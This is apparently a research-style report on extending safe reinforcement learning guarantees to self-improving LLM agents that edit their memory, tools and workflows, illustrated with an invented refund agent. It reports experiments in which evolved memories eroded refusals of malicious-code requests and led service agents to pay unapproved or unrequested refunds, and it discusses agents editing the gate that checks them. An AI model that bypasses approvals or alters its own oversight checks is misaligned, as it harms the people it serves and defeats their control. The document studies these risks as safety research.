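# Guaranteeing constraint satisfaction across every update of a self-improving agent

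## Self-improving agents and what a guarantee at every update would mean

A self-improving agent is software that carries out tasks for people and changes itself in response to how those tasks went. Most current ones are built around a large language model. Training can alter the model's weights, or the agent can keep the weights fixed and rewrite the material around the model: its instructions, its stored notes, the programs it can call, and the order of its steps. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey both routes in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* and describe changes around the model as typically faster and easier to reverse.

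In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. Some research in the field also sets limits, for example on collisions or money spent, and part of that research aims to keep the agent within its limits after every training step, not only at the end. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gave the first general method that bounds how far a single training step can push the agent past a limit. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools also moves from one version to the next, but without a training step. The question is whether a bound of that kind still holds for it.

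### The improvement loop

The harness is everything around the language model that shapes what the agent does: prompts, memory, tools, workflow and code. Ren and colleagues call it the scaffold. A version of the agent is the model together with one state of its harness. The same model in two harnesses makes two versions, which can behave quite differently on the same request because the harness determines which text reaches the model and which actions the model's output can trigger.

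Improvement runs in a loop. The version now in use, the incumbent, works through tasks and collects feedback, such as a customer's rating, a failed test or the model's own critique of what it did. From this record a proposer, often a language model itself, writes an edit to the memory, the tools or the workflow. Applying the edit to a copy of the incumbent produces a candidate. A gate then decides whether the candidate takes over. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write the rule for round t with Θ(t−1) for the incumbent, Θ′(t) for the candidate and A(t) = 1 for acceptance:

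Θ(t) = Θ′(t) if A(t) = 1, and Θ(t) = Θ(t−1) if A(t) = 0.

Adoption of a candidate is an update. After a rejection the incumbent carries on, and the next round starts from it.

The simplest gate is greedy and accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed set of validation tasks. Stricter designs separate the decision to adopt an update from the process that proposes it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires that the candidate be frozen before anyone draws its test tasks, that the proposer have no control over the test, and that no gain in task score make up for a failed mandatory constraint.

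Gates in working systems reject many proposed updates. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes customer-service agents for retail and airlines that improve both their harness and their weights. Over two rounds, 180 of 220 merged edits passed preliminary checks, and the gate kept 27 of 60 steps. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker Research Team (2026) built a gate for a personal health assistant and tested it with two deliberately risky prompt edits on three models. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, and when nothing passes, the current instructions stay in use. But the team states that the gate "supplies no statistical safety guarantee". Its thresholds apply to averages measured over a handful of runs, with no bound on how far those averages may lie from the true rates. A guarantee needs such a bound and the assumptions under which it holds.

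### An agent that handles refunds

The example used throughout is an invented shop with an agent that handles refund requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a typical decision to hand to an agent. It also recommends rating each tool's risk by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and a tool that pays out money is risky on both counts.

The constraint is that the agent may not pay more than $200 on a task without a manager's approval for that payment. The shop keeps this constraint separate from the score for quick, friendly service. A version's violation rate is the probability that it breaks the constraint on a task drawn from its normal work, and the shop limits this rate to 0.5%. The starting version, which its developers checked most carefully, has a rate of 0.2%. Over 10,000 tasks, that is about 20 unapproved payments, while the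 limit allows an average of 50.

Now the agent proposes three edits.

After a run of good ratings, the agent stores a memory note: "Customers with three years of orders are trusted; settle their claims at once." The harness inserts the note into the prompt whenever such a customer writes. The note does not mention the $200 cap, and the model may or may not interpret "at once" as permission to skip the manager's approval. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback until it offers refunds that nobody requested. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks from accumulated memory, an agent remembers full refunds for lost packages and extends them to customers who signed for the goods.

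The agent writes a new tool, a batch-refund program that takes a list of orders and pays them all in one call. Suppose the code compares each item's price with $200 but doesn't check the total. A customer who returns three items at $90 each then receives $270, and no manager is told.

Waiting for managers is slow, so the agent changes its workflow to store approvals and check for one on file before asking again. A manager approves $350 for a broken television. A week later the same customer claims $280 for a lamp, and the workflow finds the approval for the television. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) analyses a closely related problem. A system that has kept every call and every authorization but lost the links between them cannot determine whether a restored call to approve purchase 42 may reuse the old authorization or needs a new one.

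All three edits could plausibly raise the service score, and none needs an attacker. Experiments have recorded violations after edits of each kind.

### Policy, cost and constraint

The mathematics of constraints comes from reinforcement learning, so this section describes the refund agent in those terms. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In an agent like this one, the model and the harness together determine the policy, so an edit to the harness can change π without changing any of the model's weights.

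A Markov decision process describes the setting in which a policy acts. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For the refund agent, a state would hold the conversation so far, the order record and any approvals on file, and the actions would be messages, look-ups and payments. Each task is one trajectory through these states.

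Achiam and colleagues place a cost function C beside the reward. The expected cost of a policy is

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

the average, over the trajectories that π produces, of the costs at steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1 in their setting, makes later costs count for less. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more such costs and a limit d for each. A policy is feasible if

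J_C(π) ≤ d,

and the learning problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward. Feasibility at every update would mean that each policy in the sequence π₀, π₁, π₂, … meets this condition, including all those on the way to the best one.

Refund tasks end after finitely many steps, so γ can be 1. If the first unapproved payment in a task has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then J_C(π) equals the violation rate, d is 0.005, and the starting version has J_C = 0.002.

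Other choices of discount factor or cost are not equivalent. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 30 adds only 0.74 to the cost. A version that violates at step 30 in 0.6% of tasks then has an expected cost of 0.0044 and passes as feasible, although its violation rate is over the limit. Charging for every unapproved payment errs on the safe side. Ten such payments in 0.1% of tasks give an expected cost of 0.01, which is twice the limit, although the violation rate is only a fifth of the limit. The expected number of violations can never be smaller than the probability of one or more, so a bound on the count also bounds the rate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this relation a conservative approximation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a suitably built cost, meeting the constraint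 on cumulative cost implies the constraint on probability exactly at γ = 1, and otherwise up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. Meeting the constraint on probability does not imply the constraint on cumulative cost.

Edits also create a problem of definition, because a new tool adds actions that the old version did not have. Ren and colleagues give these added actions as one reason why harness updates fall outside the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. Versions can be compared only if the cost is defined by effects in the world, here money leaving the shop's account without a matching approval, rather than by the names of tools. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in the authorization experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, where they record effects independently of the program that caused them.

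### Kinds of guarantee

"The agent satisfies the constraint after every update" can mean several things, and a method that guarantees one of them may not guarantee the others.

Guarantees differ first in strength. A guarantee on expected cost limits an average. If the shop allowed an average of $1 per task in unapproved payments, a single unapproved payment of $10,000 in 10,000 tasks would satisfy the guarantee. A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory contains a violation of any size. An almost-sure constraint requires violations to have probability zero, which for the refund agent means never paying more than $200 without approval. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward.

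"With high probability" can also describe confidence in the gate's verdict. For example, with probability at least 95% over the draw of test tasks, the gate does not adopt a candidate whose violation rate exceeds 0.5%. This guarantee still allows violations. A version with a rate of exactly 0.5% satisfies it and will make about 50 unapproved payments in 10,000 tasks.

A per-update guarantee bounds the chance or size of a violation caused by one update, while a run-wide guarantee covers all the updates in a run together. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate, and it tests twenty bad candidates independently, it adopts at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Small tolerated losses also add up. If each update may raise the violation rate by 0.05 percentage points over the incumbent's, six updates can take the refund agent from 0.2% to the limit, and a seventh can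 exceed it even though every update passes its comparison with the incumbent. Lonkar addresses this problem by comparing protected capabilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest incumbent. Gao and colleagues bound a different run-wide quantity, the expected share of unacceptable updates among those accepted, which still allows some bad adoptions.

Finally, a guarantee may cover only the versions that the gate adopts, or also the candidates under test. Wachi and colleagues sort learning algorithms in much the same way, by whether safety holds during training or only after convergence. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold almost surely even while the agent learns, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses. For harness edits, whether the guarantee needs to cover candidates depends on where they are tested. The Kicker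 team used synthetic mailboxes with delivery disabled, and a candidate in a simulated shop can likewise give away money without causing a real loss. Lonkar's procedure adds a canary stage before final adoption, in which the candidate gets limited exposure in the real environment and any violations have real effects. Rollback restores the old configuration, as Lonkar points out, but cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside, such as giving away a shop's money.

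For an agent that may adopt many edits, the useful target is that, with high probability, every version adopted during the run keeps J_C(π) ≤ d for as long as it is in use.

### The argument in six premises

The case for carrying the guarantees of safe reinforcement learning over to harness edits can be set out as follows.

1. A small edit changes the agent's behaviour little.
2. Records of the old version's work predict the new version's violation rate.
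3. Where the records do not, tests of the new version on held-out tasks do.
4. Errors stay bounded over many updates.
5. A certificate stays true after adoption.
6. The agent cannot edit the gate.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond directly to two parts of constrained policy optimization, which limits how far each new policy may diverge from the last and estimates the new policy's constraint cost from samples collected by the old one. For the refund agent, the samples would be a log of its last 10,000 tasks, which the shop would use to estimate how the agent would have behaved with the note about trusted customers in its prompt. The less the note changes the agent's behavior, the more reliable this estimate is, so premise 2 depends on premise 1.

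Under premise 3, the shop runs the candidate on held-out tasks instead of relying on the log, and counts the violations. Held-out tasks are ones that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate. The gate needs a trustworthy estimate of the candidate's violation rate, which either premise 2 or premise 3 can supply. If premise 2 fails, the argument can still rely on premise 3, which does not require the edit to be small but does require the shop to pay for the tests.

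Whichever of them holds, the guarantee covers one update. Premise 4 extends it to the whole run, usually with an error budget, which is a total probability of wrong adoptions that the gate divides among its updates.

Premise 5 is about time. A certificate records the evidence on which a gate adopted a version and the conditions under which that evidence holds. Zhang and colleagues use the word for a recorded pass on a test suite and stress that it is not a formal proof. Their opening example resembles the stored approvals. An agent that checks permission before every protected action receives an edit that caches the answer, and the edited program passes the full initial suite more efficiently. The service later introduces delegated permissions, which someone upstream can revoke without changing anything the cache checks, so the agent can act on a revoked permission while the pass is still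 on record.

Premise 6 protects the other premises. Ren and colleagues list safety constraints among the control logic in the scaffold, the part that a self-improving agent edits. Even an edit that leaves the gate's code alone can affect the evidence the gate uses. Lonkar notes that a candidate may change a prompt, a retrieval policy or an output format on which later evaluation depends. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, hold that where a system can modify its evaluator or its update procedure, those modifications need tracking like any other change. If the refund agent could raise the gate's threshold from 0.5% to 5%, every later certificate would be accurate but worthless, because it would certify only the 5% threshold.

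## Three guarantees from safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had ways to replace one policy with another under a guarantee well before language-model agents began to edit their own harnesses. Constrained policy optimization keeps each training step small. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests each new policy statistically before anyone uses it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) copies the old policy wherever there is too little data to justify a change. The theorems behind these methods have explicit constants, so one can calculate how strong each guarantee is.

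### Constrained policy optimization

A training step is about to replace the current policy π_k with a new policy π. Nobody has run π yet, so any estimate of its expected cost must come from trajectories that π_k produced. The calculation uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost, on average, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π_k from then on, compared with following π_k all along. The difference between the two policies then has an exact formula,

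J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d^π and a from π,

where d^π is the distribution of states that π visits, with later visits counting for less.

To average over d^π, one would have to run π. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the states that the old policy visited, which gives a surrogate cost:

L_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d^(π_k) and a from π.

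A simplified refund agent shows what this substitution leaves out. Suppose the old version offers a refund of more than $200 in 10% of tasks and pays without approval in 2% of those cases. Its violation rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%. The new version offers such refunds in 17% of tasks and skips approval in 3.4% of them. The surrogate starts with the old 0.2% and adds the effect of more offers at the old skipping rate (0.07 × 0.02) and the effect of more skipping at the old offer rate (0.1 × 0.014). The total is 0.48%, just within the limit of 0.5%, but the true rate is 0.17 × 0.034, or about 0.58%. The surrogate omits the product of the two changes, 0.07 × 0.014, or about 0.1%.

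If both changes are small, their product is very small. Constrained policy optimization therefore restricts the new policy to a trust region, the set of policies whose distance from the old one is at most δ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the states the old policy visited. Among the policies in the trust region with L_C(π) ≤ d, the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

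The error of the surrogate has a bound, which Achiam and colleagues derive in a few steps. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. They prove that the distributions of visited states differ, in summed absolute terms, by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits that average to √(δ/2) inside the trust region. Let ε be the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's choices have in any single state. Multiplying the pieces gives their Proposition 2:

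J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, the permitted excess over the limit is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. The total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound would hold even for a policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step, and it gives no information. Bringing the excess down to 1 would require reducing δ by a factor of about 20,000, to about 0.0000005. The original experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, for which the excess is about 5,600 times ε and the greatest possible cost is 200, so the bound could be informative only if ε were below about 0.035.

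Discounting isn't really the culprit. For tasks of at most T steps without discounting, the same argument gives an excess of at most T(T − 1) · α · ε, where α limits the average total variation distance at each step. With T = 20, ε = 0.1 and the α that corresponds to δ = 0.01, this is about 2.7, and no violation rate can exceed 1. The refund agent has only 0.3 percentage points between its starting version and the limit. To keep the excess below that, α would have to be about 0.00008, meaning that the new version could act differently on roughly one step in 12,700. (A new tool can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, because the old version never used it.)

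Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does satisfy the constraint in theory. It adds the whole error term to the surrogate cost and requires the sum to stay below d. They don't use it, since it would take "too-small steps in practice".

### What the practical algorithm achieves

The bound is so loose because it combines several worst cases. It covers the case where every shift in visited states leads towards the state where the new policy does most harm, and that harm adds up over the whole horizon. In ordinary training, many shifts cancel or lead to harmless states. For small steps, the surrogate's error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, as in the refund example.

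The practical algorithm also corrects itself. It replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations around the current parameters, solves the simplified problem, and then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints. At the next update it measures the cost again with new trajectories, which totaled 50,000 to 100,000 time steps per update in the 2017 experiments. If the policy has overshot so far that no policy in the trust region appears to meet the constraints, a recovery step ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most of the tasks, the cost also included a safety margin based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

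This worked fairly well with simulated robots. The cost of a simple point robot followed the limit almost exactly, and the costs of the other robots stayed close to their limits. But an algorithm that targets the limit will sometimes exceed it, and the correction comes one update late, after the policy that broke the limit has already run. For the refund agent, that would mean real unapproved payments, unless the shop collected the trajectories in a simulation.

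More recent measurements are less encouraging where violations must be rare. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) allowed an episode's total cost to exceed its limit with a probability of at most 2%. They gave constrained policy optimization a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit and 0 otherwise, the same kind of cost as the refund agent's. They compared it with their own method, Canary, over 30 training runs on each of three tasks: a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), navigation around hazards (PointGoal) and a walk across a frozen lake (IcyLake). The results below are averages over the second half of training.

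| Task | Method | Violation rate (at most 2% allowed) | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Constrained policy optimization | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | Constrained policy optimization | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | Constrained policy optimization | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

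Part of the difficulty is that estimates of a rare violation rate are noisy. If violations occur at rate p, an estimate of p from N episodes has a relative error of about 1/√(pN). The refund agent's rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 tasks would contain about two violations, and the relative error would be about 70%. Canary instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, so every episode with some cost contributes to the estimate. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by λ or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). This helps only if the share of episodes with some cost is larger than the violation rate that the constraint allows. It doesn't help the refund agent, because only 0.2% of the starting version's tasks have any cost and the limit is 0.5%.

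Canary's good results don't confirm its theorem either. Its worst-case bound has the same (1 − γ)² in the denominator, and the experiments used γ = 1 for costs, which makes the bound infinite. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run settled at a point that failed the Cantelli constraint. Violation rates were still low because that constraint is much stricter than the real requirement. Tangri and Calliess also point out that their bounds, like the 2017 bounds, ignore error in estimating costs and advantages from samples.

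Other recent methods also violate constraints during training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its method stayed feasible for most but not all training iterations, on tasks where methods with an adjustable penalty tended to oscillate around the limit. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), violation rates on two navigation tasks fell quickly early in training and then stayed low, while on two harder tasks they were low only towards the end. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measure how often violations occur during training and how quickly a method returns to safety after one, which is sensible but would be unnecessary if every update were safe.

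All these limits on expected cost still allow individual violations, and so does limiting the expected worst cost in an episode instead of the total. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that controlling only the expected worst cost can still leave violations at a noticeable rate when their distribution has a long tail.

### High-confidence policy improvement

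Thomas and colleagues' algorithm takes a set of recorded trajectories, a minimum acceptable return ρ₋ and an error probability δ, and returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". It guarantees that the probability of returning a policy with a true expected return below ρ₋ is at most δ, and it doesn't require a small step.

The algorithm judges a policy that nobody has run by reweighting the records of the old one. This is importance weighting. Each recorded trajectory τ receives the weight

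w(τ) = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t),

the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one, multiplied over all steps. If every action open to the new policy was also open to the old one, the average of weight times return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return.

Suppose the refund agent's log has 1,000 large refunds, and the old version paid 20 of them without approval. The new version would do this 4% of the time instead of 2%. Each of the 20 violations then has a weight of 0.04/0.02 = 2, so they count as 40, and the estimated rate is 4%, which matches the new version's true rate. Over many steps, the weights can vary widely. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that trajectory has a weight of about 38, and a few such records can dominate the average. Laroche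 and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the data this approach requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside four fifths of the trajectories for a safety test and use the other fifth for the search.
2. Search for the policy with the best predicted return among those that seem likely to pass the test. This policy is the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test data, which played no part in the search.
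4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and otherwise answer "No Solution Found".

The data are split because a search on the test data would find policies that look safe by luck, since each policy considered is another chance for an unsafe one to pass. Testing a single candidate once keeps the error rate at δ. This guarantee covers only one use of the procedure, and repeated use needs a separate argument.

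Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of the weighted returns, but gives a conservative bound. A t-test assumes that their average follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data. In a simulated problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the procedure with the concentration inequality approved no changes with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900, or with 400 when the search guarded better against overfitting. They also ran the procedure repeatedly, in a variant that reuses old test data. The proof doesn't strictly hold for this variant after the first change of policy. In these runs, the procedure with the bootstrap approved improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, and the rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% with every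 method, against the 5% allowed.

These guarantees depend on the environment staying the same. In the paper's words, "we must assume that the future will somehow reflect the past". The distribution of starting situations, and the rules that produce observations, rewards and next states, must not change between the time the records are collected and the time the new policy is used. If they change, the guarantees are only approximate. For the refund agent, a holiday season with a different mix of customers would be enough to make them approximate.

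#### From a bound on return to a bound on cost

The theorem is about return, but it also applies to violations if we define the return as R = 1 − C, where C is 1 if a task contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then one minus the violation rate, so the shop's limit of 0.5% becomes ρ₋ = 0.995. A lower bound of 0.996 on the expected return is an upper bound of 0.4% on the violation rate.

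Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, weight the costs directly. With ρ̂ for the average of the n weighted costs and σ for their standard deviation, their upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is

ρ̂ + t · σ/√n,

where t is the matching percentile of Student's t distribution. For k constraints they test each at δ/k, so the total error probability stays at δ, and they keep the old policy if no candidate passes.

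The choice between the two routes matters because the concentration inequality cuts off very large weighted returns. This lowers their average, which is harmless in a lower bound on return. Cutting off weighted costs in the same way would make a candidate look safer than it is, so the version without distributional assumptions needs the form R = 1 − C. Actions that the old policy never took also make the estimate too low, which is safe for returns but dangerous for costs.

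But R = 1 − C makes the estimate noisier. Nearly every task has a return of 1, so the average includes the random variation in nearly all the weights, not only in the weights of the few violations. If the weights have a variance of 1, a t-test at 95% on the refund agent's 10,000 logged tasks has a margin of about 1.6 percentage points, more than three times the limit. To cut the margin to 0.3 points, the shop would need about 300,000 tasks.

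Berducci and Grosu tested their method on balancing a pole on a cart. With a badly chosen learning rate, ordinary training produced wild swings in cost, while their method improved steadily but more slowly. Their procedure checks a candidate after each of several rounds of training against the same test data, and returns the first that passes. However, their proof covers only one such check, so the real error probability can be higher than δ. *SNPL* (2025) addresses this reuse of test data by adding random noise to the selection, which limits how much the choice of candidates can depend on the data, and by correcting the confidence bounds accordingly. It too returns the old policy when no candidate passes.

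### Baseline bootstrapping

SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, restricts how the new policy can differ from the old one and has no final test. The algorithm counts how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy. The remaining probability in each state goes to whichever action looks best, among those recorded there at least N∧ times, in a model of the environment estimated from the same records.

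Suppose the refund agent has met one situation 5,000 times. It asked for a photo 3,000 times, offered a replacement 1,995 times and paid at once 5 times. With a threshold of 100, the new policy still pays at once in 0.1% of cases, even if all five payments earned excellent ratings. In the other 99.9%, it takes the better of the two well-recorded actions. An action that the old policy never took has no records and an old probability of zero, so the new policy never takes it either.

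The guarantee is relative to the old policy: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ lower. For |X| states, |A| actions and returns between −V_max and V_max, it holds if every pair occurs at least

N∧ = 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

times. Take 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.01) = 80,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, which makes about 2 million visits to each of the 100 pairs. This is for a world the size of a 5 × 5 grid. The theorem for the case where some pairs fall short and the new policy copies the old one there has an error term twice as large, less whatever improvement the estimated model predicts. If the model predicts no improvement, the threshold rises to about 8 million.

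The SPIBB experiments on such a grid used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. With the numbers above, a threshold of 20 permits a loss of about 64, although no two returns can differ by more than 2. Yet over 100,000 repetitions with newly generated records, SPIBB was almost always at least as good as the old policy, even in the worst 1% of runs. The exceptions combined low thresholds with records of only ten trajectories. Ordinary learning from the same records sometimes produced disastrous policies because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice. As with constrained policy optimization, the idea behind the method is useful even at settings where the theorem guarantees nothing.

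Later research has reduced the data requirement without removing it. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give a threshold without the term 2^|X|, which reduces the logarithm from about 705 to about 22 for 1,000 states and 4 actions. They also pool records from different situations known to share the same probabilities, such as a floor that is equally slippery everywhere, and report gains in data efficiency of several orders of magnitude. But they acknowledge that practitioners generally set the threshold by hand rather than use the value the theory requires. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a smaller relaxation, which is to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the records when they are unknown.

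For a constraint, the return can again be defined as one minus the cost. The new policy's violation rate then exceeds the old one's by at most ζ, but the algorithm would minimise violations instead of improving the service. For the refund agent, ζ could be at most 0.003. Since the threshold grows with 1/ζ², the required visits to each pair rise from 2 million to about 2.3 billion. Real customer conversations also have far more than 25 states.

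### What the methods assume

| | Constrained policy optimization | High-confidence policy improvement | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Action probabilities that change smoothly with adjustable parameters | Known action probabilities for both the old and the new policy | Known action probabilities for the old policy, or estimates of them |
| Data | New trajectories from the current policy before each update; the theorem ignores sampling error | Independent trajectories, each labelled with the policy that produced it; test data that played no part in the search | Records of the old policy at work, with many visits to every pair where the new policy may differ |
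| Environment | A fixed Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1 | A fixed Markov decision process, possibly one the agent observes only in part, with tasks of limited length | A fixed Markov decision process with a finite and, in practice, small number of states and actions |
| Update | A small average change in action probabilities | A change of any size that passes one test, though large changes make the estimate very noisy | Changes only where records are plentiful; elsewhere an exact copy of the old policy |

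## How edits to memory, tools and workflows have led to violations

Constrained policy optimization, high-confidence policy improvement and baseline bootstrapping all treat an update as a change in action probabilities. An edit to the harness changes text or code, and its effect on those probabilities depends on how the model responds. Since 2025, several groups have measured how safely agents behave before and after such edits. In most of their experiments, the agents became less safe, usually while their task scores improved.

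### What each edit changes

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, tools and workflow as parts of an agent's state besides the model's parameters.

A memory edit adds, rewrites or deletes stored text. The text takes effect only when the harness copies it into a prompt, often because a new task resembles an old one. In Reflexion, an early example, the agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads the note before trying again. Gong and colleagues warn that such notes can lose the conditions under which a lesson held. The refund agent's note about trusted customers is copied only into conversations with those customers. The shop can delete the note in a second, but any later notes the agent based on it will remain.

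A tool edit adds or changes a program that the agent can run, and takes effect when the model calls it. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a library of programs that worked and reuses them in later tasks. A tool edit can also add new actions, as the refund agent's batch program did. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the growth of tool libraries as an irreversible ratchet, because selection almost never favours losing a capability, so a dangerous tool that proves useful stays. This is a tendency of the selection process, and the programs themselves are still easy to delete.

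A workflow edit changes the steps between a request and a result: how often the harness calls the model, what each prompt contains, and which output goes forward. Starting with the next task, it affects every task that uses the changed steps. AFlow represents workflows as code and searches for better ones with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries variations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Even apart from constraint violations, an edit that helps with some tasks can hurt performance on others. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), a workflow that evolved on complex tasks became bloated and did worse on simple tasks that the agent had already mastered. Restoring the old code undoes a workflow edit but doesn't remove files that the new steps created, such as the refund agent's store of approvals.

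It is mostly unclear whether removing an unsafe edit repairs an agent. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on what happens to material derived from such an edit, or how the agent behaves once it starts adapting again.

### Memory

Shao and colleagues had the coding agent SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Without the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and the attack succeeded in the other 0.6%. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% and the attack succeeded in 20.6%, while the remaining 25% were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The agent's success rate on 50 ordinary software problems rose from 46% to 60%.

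The two prompts differed in more than the strategies, because the second was much longer and also told the agent to learn from earlier successes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether length alone could explain such a result. They collected memories only from harmless tasks and then gave seven models harmful tasks from three benchmarks. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. In a second experiment, the agent kept adding memories as it worked, and GPT-4o's success rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22% with the memories and was 17% with the additional instructions.

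The content of an agent's memory affects safety even when every entry is harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and attributed most of them to memories that describe how to do something, such as lighting a flame, without describing when not to. Retrieving more memories made the problem worse. Storing examples of refusals limited the problem but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

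Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to the refund agent. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's memory contained three past successes and three failures, in which high ratings accompanied some bad habit. When asked "What is your exchange policy?", a service agent with such a memory issued a refund. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memory. With it, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases in one run, and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. A language model judged the responses, but human judges disagreed with at most two of its verdicts per agent.

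People wrote the memories in these 40 cases, so the cases measure how models act on a misleading record, not how often an agent would write one. To study that, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own memory, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60 and then jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund shortly before the jump and received a high rating for it. Ten queries are too few to establish the size of the jump, but the cause is plausible, and the same thing could easily happen in a real shop.

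*MemEvoBench* measures how much biased ratings contribute to unsafe behavior, using memory pools that mix correct and deliberately misleading entries. Across nine models, the average unsafe rate over three rounds was 76%, 75% and 80% without ratings, and 72%, 85% and 88% with simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts. Results from the control without memory are more mixed than the benchmark's summary suggests. When the agent only had to answer questions, removing the memory cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's unsafe rate in the first round from 67% to 27%. On tasks with tools, the two Qwen models in the control had unsafe rates of 77% and 78% both with and without memory, so memory is unlikely to have made them unsafe there.

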